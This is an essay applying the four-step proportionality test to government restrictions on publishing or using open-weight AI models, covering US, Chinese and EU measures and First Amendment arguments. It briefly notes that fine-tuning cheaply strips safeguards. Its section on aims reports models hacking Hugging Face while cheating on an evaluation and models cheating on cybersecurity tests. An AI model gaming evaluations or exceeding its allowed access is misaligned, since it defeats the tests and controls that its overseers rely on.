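# Applying the Proportionality Test to Restrictions on Releasing AI Model Weights

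## Open weights, the ways of restricting them, and the four-step test

The proportionality test is a legal method for deciding whether a government may limit a right or another legally protected interest. Courts ask four questions in order. Is the aim of the measure legitimate? Does the measure serve that aim? Would a milder measure serve it as well? Does the benefit of the measure outweigh the harm to the right or interest? Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other jurisdictions apply some version of the test, in matters ranging from pharmacy licences to police surveillance. The same questions fit the restrictions that governments have begun to consider on AI models that anyone can download and run.

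### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. A comparatively short program uses them in multiplications and additions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training produces the weights, at great expense for the most capable models, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

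An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source AI" because many "open" releases leave out the data or the full code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings) describes a spectrum from closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, to fully open-source models. Open-weight models lie between the two. The weights matter more than the missing data when deciding whether to restrict a release, because the weights are enough to reuse or alter the model.

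However, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A small firm may therefore rent such a model from a company that hosts it. The host can monitor how its customers use the model, but the original developer cannot.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Users send requests and receive answers through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can scan this traffic for misuse, suspend an account, replace the model overnight for every user, or switch it off.

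A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, because the model runs on other people's hardware. The think tank CNAS (2024) observed that the developer then cannot see dangerous uses, whereas a provider that hosts its model can, at least in theory. The developer can publish a corrected version, but existing copies of the old one keep working. Users can also undo the safeguards that training put into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. According to Özcan and colleagues, users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations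 often miss the change.

The largest loss when a developer publishes a model's weights is the ability to withdraw them. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (July 2026) that neither the company nor a government can take the files back once they are out. Licence terms are a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade military use. Copies are also hard to find because people adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which would leave governments some means of acting after release.

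Open weights give users roughly the control that the developer loses. Nobody upstream can read their prompts, change the model they use or cut off their access. The last of these advantages mattered in the summer of 2026, when the US government restricted access to leading hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI and, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, interest in open models grew. Restricting open weights takes these advantages away from users. It also stops developers from publishing something they made, which may or may not count as speech.

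### Three kinds of restriction, and what governments had done by late 2026

Proposals for restricting open weights mostly take one of three forms, and they bind different people.

- **Use ban:** a rule forbidding a country's companies to use foreign open-weight models. It binds users and leaves the foreign developer free to publish.
- **Publication ban:** a rule forbidding anyone to publish weights above a set level of dangerous capability. It binds developers, and anyone else who might upload the files.
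- **Testing duty:** a duty to have capable models tested before release, with a power to refuse release. It also binds developers, but a model that passes goes out.

Two other measures apply to hosted models as well. Gated access restricts the use of a model, or of its more dangerous abilities, according to measured capability or who the user is. A deployment pause is a temporary order or decision not to release a model, or to withdraw one already released.

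By the autumn of 2026, none of the United States, China and the European Union had fully adopted a use ban, a publication ban or a testing duty, but each had moved some way towards a different one.

**The United States** came closest to a use ban. In July 2026 officials were considering regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article based on reporting by Axios. A year earlier the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The article seems to go too far in treating such a listing as an effective block on American access. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is already on the list, yet the House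 Homeland Security Committee describes the weights of Zhipu's newest model as publicly available. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it.

In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no blanket ban and no listing over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Zhou described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. The House committees' report followed in November, after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Its foreword compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove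 it. This is a serious argument for acting early, but none of the headings in the report's recommendations names a ban. They cover building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction and setting durable rules with allies. The committees may have shown restraint because, as they found, the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance that the market wants.

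American developers have stayed free to publish weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the bureau's reason, which was that the benefits of letting developers publish "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework aimed at open weights, and the restrictions of summer 2026 concerned hosted models. Openness has also had strong political support. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight development, and an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August 2026 pressed for more of it.

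China is the most likely place to find a publication ban, since its developers publish the strongest open models and its government could stop them. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 in which officials discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

The proposal that emerged was much milder. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published draft additions to the country's catalogue of controlled exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, issued jointly with the science ministry). The additions cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Some would go on a prohibited list and could not be exported, and others would go on a restricted list and need an export licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that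 the restricted list would include models with more than two trillion parameters (roughly, weights).

The controls favour openness in several ways. They don't cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. For future open releases, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (a spokesperson's answers to reporters), promised automatic licences, so that in most cases a developer could export as soon as it had reported. The ministry also doesn't count access through an API, a website or an app as an export of the technology. The controls mainly burden private transfers, such as installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. This is odd if the worry is misuse, because the developer at least knows who the customer is.

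The prohibited list, by contrast, includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), reports that it also includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. An automatic licence can hardly apply to something that no one may export, so putting such technology on the open internet would presumably break the rule, although the ministry did not address this in its remarks on open source. If that reading is right, this narrow prohibition is the closest that any of the three jurisdictions comes to a publication ban. However, the draft defines the forbidden technology by its function and training data rather than by measured capability, as a publication ban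 would.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft's consultation period ran to November 15. In the meantime, a registration duty has applied since October 16. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and they must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The announcement's list of main items does not include test results, so this is not a testing duty. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), another ChinaTechNews article, cites an account affiliated with Chinese state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week.

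Commentators largely agree about Beijing's direction. Webster argued in August that Beijing wants both openness and control and had not settled the balance. He inferred that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, since they could have prevented it and did not. Two months later, Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that the draft showed Beijing could stop open releases but had not decided to do so. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax fit that reading.

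The European Union has the most developed law on the subject, which resembles a testing duty but lacks one part of it. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

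The exemption depends on the licence as well as on whether the weights can be downloaded. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny it to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. According to the House committees, some new licences from Chinese developers require such negotiation. A model under one of these licences would probably count as open-weight in ordinary speech but fall outside the European exemption.

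A provider also loses the exemption when its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, though this last duty has much less purpose when the provider gives the weights away. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

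No European authority has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so none has the power to refuse it. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which it could fine providers for breaches. A recall works for a hosted model but cannot retrieve copies of published weights, which is the main reason a testing duty, as defined here, has to include a decision before release.

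### The four steps

A court, or anyone else reviewing a measure, takes the steps in this order.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Can the purpose of the measure justify limiting the right at all?
2. **Suitability.** Does the measure advance its aim to some degree?
3. **Necessity.** Would a less restrictive measure serve the aim equally well?
4. **Balancing.** Does the gain to the aim justify the loss to the right or interest?

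A measure that fails any step is disproportionate. The reviewer can stop at that step, and a court that has the power will strike the measure down or refuse to apply it.

Suppose a town bans wood-burning stoves to reduce winter smoke. Clean air is a legitimate aim, but the ban would fail this first step if the council's real purpose were to drive out the poorer households that rely on wood. The second step, suitability, is easy to satisfy. The ban passes even if stoves cause only a tenth of the smoke, and fails only if it does nothing to improve the air.

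Necessity is harder. If a cheap filter would remove as much smoke as the ban, the ban fails and the town must require filters instead. If the filter would remove only 70 per cent as much, the ban passes, because the filter is milder but does not serve the aim *equally well*. Many cases depend on that condition. Whether the last 30 per cent is worth taking away some families' only affordable heating is a question for balancing. A town that loses on necessity still gets the same clean air by milder means, while one that loses on balancing has to live with some of the smoke.

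The method grew out of German administrative law. In the late nineteenth century, Prussian courts began reviewing police orders and limiting the police to measures that the danger required. The Federal Constitutional Court brought the idea into constitutional law in its 1958 Pharmacy judgment. A Bavarian law let the authorities refuse to license a new pharmacy if the area did not need one or if it would hurt existing pharmacies too much. The court accepted public health as an aim but struck the restriction down. It held that the state may keep qualified people out of a profession only to avert serious and demonstrable dangers to an overriding public interest, and must first consider milder controls, such as rules on how pharmacists make and sell medicines. German courts worked out the four-step sequence in later cases.

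Canada's Supreme Court adopted a closely related test in *R. v. Oakes* in 1986. Police had found David Oakes with a small quantity of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to traffic in it unless he proved otherwise. The court agreed that fighting the drug trade was important enough to limit a right. But possessing a small amount does not rationally show an intent to sell, so the presumption failed the second step, suitability, which Canadian lawyers call rational connection.

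Proportionality is a general principle of European Union law. The Court of Justice was using it by 1970, and it is now written into the Treaty on European Union and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court applies it unevenly, and in many cases it stops at necessity, without a separate balancing step. American courts do not use the four-step test under that name, but strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard for limits on constitutional rights, requires the government to use the least restrictive means.

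### Who could use it

Courts are the obvious users of the four-step test, but they need jurisdiction and usually rule only after someone has challenged a measure. A European judge could use the Charter to review an order to withdraw a model. Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation for violating constitutional rights, so in China the test is mainly useful to the officials who write the rules and to outside critics.

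Legislators can apply the test before they vote. A member of Congress drafting a use ban would have to say which danger it addresses and why procurement rules or a duty to disclose which model a product contains would not work as well.

Regulators already use parts of the test. When the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights in January 2025, it answered the balancing question, though the word "currently" left room to change that answer. China's Ministry of Commerce uses the language of necessity when it defends its draft as precise and limited in scope, with automatic licences where it sees less risk. Neither statement covers all four steps. A regulator who went through them all would have to write down which milder measures it had rejected and why.

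A laboratory reviewing its own release is in a different position, because withholding its weights does not infringe anyone's legal right to them. It can still ask what danger it wants to avert, whether withholding the weights averts it, whether a delay or a smaller model would work as well, and what researchers and customers lose. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for these decisions, so one company could freely publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. The four questions would make it easier to see where two laboratories differ, though they would not make the laboratories agree. A company also has no opposing party to contest its answers, and it may have a commercial interest in the result, whether it sells hosted access to a closed model or hopes to win users with an open one.

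## Whose freedom a restriction limits

A court applies the four steps only after someone shows that a measure limits a legally protected right or interest. If the measure limits no such right or interest, the government does not have to justify it under this test, even if it is unwise.

In Germany it is very easy to show that a restriction limits a constitutional right. The Basic Law, the country's constitution, protects a general freedom of action, and in 1989 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this covers even riding a horse in the woods. Uploading a model's weights would be covered too, as would a company's running them. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more rights than most constitutions, including freedom of expression (which covers receiving information), freedom of scientific research, privacy and the freedom to conduct a business.

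In American law, by contrast, an ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, which almost every law has. Courts usually apply stricter review only when a law touches a specially protected right, such as speech. American lawyers therefore argue at length about whether model weights are speech, while a German court could go straight to the four steps of the proportionality test. The choice of right still matters in Germany, because courts tend to review limits on publishing research more closely than limits on trade.

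### Developers, researchers and users

Developers can argue that a publication ban or a testing requirement restricts their freedom of expression or their freedom to conduct a business. In Europe, the business claim is easier to establish than the expression claim, but it is also weaker because the EU's Court of Justice lets governments restrict business in many ways. A developer who cannot publish weights can usually still sell hosted access.

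Researchers can also claim that a restriction limits their freedom. Some publish weights as part of their results, and others need someone else's weights for their experiments. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) points out, in reviewing earlier work, that researchers with the weights can attack a model's safeguards more forcefully and examine its internal workings. The EU Charter explicitly protects freedom of research. In the United States, researchers would mostly have to rely on free speech.

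A ban on using a model limits its users' freedom. An American company that wants to run a Chinese model must rely on its own rights rather than the developer's, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases such a claim on the right to receive information, whatever its source. A good precedent is the Supreme Court's 1965 decision to strike down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. That precedent applies much better to a person who downloads a model to read its answers than to a company that uses one to sort invoices. Salib, a law professor who denies that AI outputs have a protected speaker, would still give weaker protection to tools that help people speak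 or listen, as courts do with loudspeakers.

Privacy is a less certain basis for a challenge. A use ban may push people towards hosted services whose providers can read their prompts, but it doesn't give the government that access. A court might treat the loss of privacy as a harm to weigh later rather than as a limit on the right itself. Independence from a provider is not a constitutional right in any of the three jurisdictions, though in Europe a company could present it as part of its freedom to run its business.

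### The American dispute over weights

The argument that weights are speech begins with a dispute over exporting encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code (the text of a program as people write it) and in English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence to "export" any of the three. When the Commerce Department took over the rules, it counted posting encryption software on the internet as export if foreigners could access it. It exempted printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk.

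In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. The judges reasoned that cryptographers write source code partly for each other to read, much as mathematicians write equations. Requiring permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens and that American courts are especially hostile to.

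The decision has less authority than its fame suggests. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. Other courts followed the reasoning anyway. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was also speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

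Rozenshtein thinks weights, unlike source code, are not protected speech. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what billions of weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. People use weights to make a machine do something, not to communicate with each other. He compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training but not the weights. They overstate the precedent when they say that the Ninth Circuit rejected protection for object code, since by Rozenshtein's account the court expressly left that question open.

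Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes the weights either, since an automated process produces them. More recently, *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concluded that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees. He regards a language model as data representing a body of human speech, not as instructions. Developers choose that speech and how much each part should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expressive, even when an algorithm does it. Paradis also thinks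 it doesn't matter that nobody can read the model's weights, because nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. The trial judge in Bernstein's case had made a similar point, according to the legal site Internet Library, by comparing source code to the roll of a player piano.

The comparison with recordings is weaker than it looks, because a piano roll plays a particular piece that somebody chose, whereas a model writes things that its developer never composed or foresaw. Paradis accepts that models generally don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but finds no rule that they must. His point about editorial choice is stronger, though it supports a right to decide how to train a model more than a right to distribute the weights. For example, a ban on publishing models that can design pathogens would still let a developer train its model to express any political views.

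Researchers do read weights, in a sense, by examining them with software, and they need the actual files to do it. Rozenshtein responds with an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because if being worth studying were enough, the First Amendment would cover everything.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The latest important appellate ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerned files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that some code is speech, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to show which kind their files were. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned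 the Supreme Court in August, asking whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify as speech.

If courts apply the Third Circuit's approach to weights, the answer could change from one release to the next. A university group that publishes a model with a paper, so that others can study how it works, would have a stronger claim than a company that uploads a coding model to win customers. This approach seems sensible, though it gives developers little certainty before they publish.

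### Building in safeguards whatever the answer

Legislators don't have to wait for the courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher had given lawmakers similar advice a year earlier. They list four safeguards that courts look for when officials license expression:

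- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Under the encryption rules, officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but this period stopped running if they referred the application to the president, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

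A testing duty could avoid these faults fairly easily if the law defined what counts as failing, gave the testers a deadline and allowed an appeal. This would reduce safety somewhat, since a developer who knows the pass mark can train towards it, and the deadline may arrive before the testers have finished. But the same features would help in a proportionality review, because a court can hardly judge whether a refusal was necessary if nobody recorded the reason.

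The American system of 2026 did not meet this standard. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had not published, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

If weights count as speech, procedure alone probably could not make a publication ban lawful. Mark and Scher warn that an outright prohibition comes close to a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge found such a danger and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

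### American scrutiny and the four steps

If weights get some protection, an American court has to choose a level of scrutiny. It applies strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate speech without regard to content or that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Both levels overlap with the four steps of the proportionality test, but neither covers all of them.

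| Proportionality step | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The interest must be compelling, which is a higher bar | The interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing speech |
| Suitability | The law must serve the interest, and courts distrust one that ignores much of the same danger | The law must further the interest |
| Necessity | The government must use the least restrictive means that would work as well | The law must not burden much more speech than needed, but need not be the mildest option |
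| Balancing | No separate step | No separate step, though speakers must keep other ways to communicate |

American strict scrutiny lacks the proportionality test's balancing step. American judges do weigh speech against other interests, but mostly in advance, when they decide which level of scrutiny a type of law deserves. Once a law has passed strict scrutiny, the court doesn't ask whether the added safety justifies the loss of speech. The four-step proportionality test, in turn, has no equivalent of the American distinction between laws that target content and laws that don't, although a European court may consider the same facts when it decides how strictly to review a law.

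The level of scrutiny could determine whether a court upholds a publication ban. If a milder measure, such as a testing duty, would prevent just as much harm, the ban would fail both strict scrutiny and the necessity step of the proportionality test. It might survive intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require the government to choose the mildest measure.

Lawyers disagree about which level of scrutiny would apply. Mark and Scher think a court could well treat safety tests as content-based, since testers look at text such as instructions for making a bioweapon. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, expect intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare a release restriction to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which incidentally stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works for a rule about what a model enables people to do, but less well if the only evidence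 of danger is what the model writes.

The closest precedent for a use ban is the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025. The law firm Benesch explains that the court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data security was unrelated to the content of the videos. The court also regarded the law as a conditional ban, since selling the company would have lifted it. Neither point applies easily to open weights, because a Chinese model running on an American company's own computers need not send any data to its developer, and a sale would not lift a plain use ban. If officials said they feared propaganda in the model's answers, they would be objecting to content and would risk strict scrutiny.

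Restrictions on releasing weights also face legal obstacles in the United States beyond free speech protections. Mark and Scher expect that agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could require approval for releases. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

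### Bird flu and publication as export

Europe has also had a dispute over whether publishing can count as exporting. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The group submitted its results to the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript abroad would count as exporting sensitive technology under EU rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, received it in April 2012 and published that June.

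Erasmus went to court over whether a licence had been needed at all. The EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a district court read both exemptions narrowly and sided with the government. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

Although the government granted the licence, Fouchier lost some time and had to ask permission. That already limits scientific freedom, though much less than a refusal would. The case also shows that exemptions for public information can't help the first person to publish something. The automatic licences in China's draft export controls would fill that gap.

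A reader of Fouchier's virology paper still needed a laboratory, a virus and years of training to repeat the work, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can load a model's weights and run it immediately. This difference strengthens the case for controlling weights and weakens the claim that publishing them is simply scientific communication.

### When a laboratory keeps its own weights

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) notes that Anthropic had released no open-weight models by July 2026. Anthropic's choice not to release weights infringes no one's constitutional rights, because the First Amendment binds the government, and the EU Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. If weights are speech, an order to publish them would raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment also protects the choice not to speak.

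If a laboratory withholds a model because of a regulator's threat, a court could treat the decision as the regulator's. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A request without a threat is harder to classify, and an unpublished licensing framework makes it harder to tell requests from threats.

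The law presumes that people are free to publish and requires the state to justify interfering. A laboratory that decides freely whether to release its weights has no such presumption to overcome. It can still use the four steps, but it must choose for itself when a review is due and whose losses count. It could reasonably start with the people listed above. Their losses will usually be smaller than under a state ban, since one company's refusal leaves every other developer free to publish.

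### Who uses open weights, and what they would lose

The Third Circuit dismissed the gun-file case for lack of facts, and a challenge to a restriction on weights could fail in the same way. Developers would need to show what they or their readers express through the weights, and users would need to show what they do with an open model that they can't do with a hosted one. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that most people don't need the weights, since they already use models such as ChatGPT in the cloud.

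Lee and colleagues give some idea of who needs downloadable weights. They closely analysed 134 discussion threads, posted between March 2023 and January 2025, from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. Members wanted control above all. One complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their workflow. Another used models in therapy and had to keep patients' information on local hardware. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of words) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider. Many also liked to experiment or wanted models without the usual content filters.

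The same people said that open models were hard to install and generally less capable than hosted ones, and some found hosted services cheaper for heavy work. A restriction would remove an option that these people already used selectively.

This is evidence that the interests are real, but it doesn't show how common they are. The study covers enthusiasts in one forum, and its data end well before the restrictions of summer 2026 gave users a new reason to worry about hosted access. It is also a poor guide to the effects of a publication ban, because hobbyists mostly run small models, while a ban would apply to the most capable ones, which few people could run at home. Companies, universities and hosting firms with powerful hardware would probably lose the most.

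Better evidence would separate users by model size, type of work and where the model runs. The important figure for a use ban is how many companies could switch to an American or European model, and at what price. For a publication ban, it is how many need the newest weights rather than last year's. The main effect of a testing duty on models that pass is delay, so a reviewer would want to know how long the tests take and who can't wait. The measured benefits of open weights belong to the balancing step, but a reviewer will have trouble measuring what users lose without knowing who they are.

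## Legitimate aim: what danger the restriction is meant to prevent

Once someone has shown that a restriction limits a right, the government must state the restriction's purpose. Governments rarely lose at this step. The European Convention on Human Rights lists the purposes that can justify limits on free expression, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime, and these are broad enough that a government can fit nearly any measure under one of them. Canadian courts require a "pressing and substantial" aim and usually find that the government has one.

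This step matters mainly because the other three depend on what the aim is. When Canada's Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising in 1995, Justice Beverley McLachlin warned that stating an aim too broadly exaggerates its importance and spoils the rest of the analysis. The ban's aim, she wrote, was to stop advertisements from persuading people to smoke, not to protect the public from tobacco in general.

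"National security" is too broad in just this way. Almost any restriction on foreign software serves national security a little, on some reading of the phrase, so a reviewer who accepts it has very little left to test. "Delay novices' access to help with biological weapons" is much better. It names an actor, a harm and a result that someone could measure, and it could turn out to be wrong. Perhaps models don't help novices much, or novices can get the same help elsewhere. (An official who wants the measure to survive review has an obvious reason to prefer the vaguer phrase.)

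People most often leave out the actor when they describe the danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers' risk assessments routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. It proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Legislators could use the same list, because a law meant to stop novices needs different evidence from one meant to stop a state weapons programme.

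### The aims on offer

Supporters of restrictions on weights have offered five main aims.

| Aim | Could it justify a restriction? | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing biological misuse | Yes | Delay novices' access to help with biological weapons |
| Preventing cyberattacks | Yes | Stop unskilled attackers from breaking into company networks with a downloaded model |
| Preventing loss of control over AI systems | Yes | Keep models that evade oversight in tests off computers where their developer can't shut them down |
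| Denying a rival state a military gain | Yes | Keep a named country's armed forces from getting an ability they lack |
| Protecting domestic firms from competition | Generally not | None |

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Preventing this is a legitimate aim, but the evidence isn't specific to open weights. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said that every model it had tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. So the behaviour is real, and publishing weights makes it harder to stop, but it's unclear whether publishing them also makes it more likely.

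A restriction can deny a rival a military gain only if the rival doesn't already have the weights. A ban on publishing American weights could keep them from the Chinese army, at least for a while. Banning American companies from using Chinese weights wouldn't serve that aim, since China already has them, but it could serve another legitimate security aim, avoiding dependence on a hostile country's technology. That was the point of the House committees' comparison with Huawei.

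Protection from competition is the one aim in the table that courts commonly reject. In the Pharmacy judgment, Germany's constitutional court said that shielding existing pharmacists from competitors could never justify keeping others out of the profession. The EU's Court of Justice likewise rejects purely economic reasons for restricting trade between member states. When applying their most lenient standard of review, US federal appeals courts disagree about whether protecting an industry from rivals is a legitimate purpose in itself.

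Stopping theft of intellectual property is a legitimate aim, not a protectionist one, even when the victims are large domestic companies. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regards this as such theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Masnick thinks "theft" is the wrong word, because distillation means learning from another model's answers, much as the American laboratories trained on other people's writing. Even if the officials are right, this aim would apply only to models built by illicit distillation, not to Chinese models as a class.

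Other statements mix acceptable and unacceptable aims. Forlini says the proposed use ban is meant to prevent a crippling cyber incident and keep America's lead. Keeping a military lead is a legitimate aim, but keeping a lead in sales is much more doubtful. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment is similarly ambiguous, warning that foreign progress in AI was "challenging US economic competitiveness and national security advantages". A reviewer should require the government to choose which of these aims it is relying on.

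### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over aims intensified after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights within days. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Reports soon emerged that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The industry responded with a joint letter four days after those reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

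Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibition. It argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. It also argued that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

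Most of this is a dispute about means and belongs to the later steps of the test. The demand for demonstrated harms does concern the aim, but it is too strict. Governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has been hurt, and once weights are published, they have few ways to act after harm occurs.

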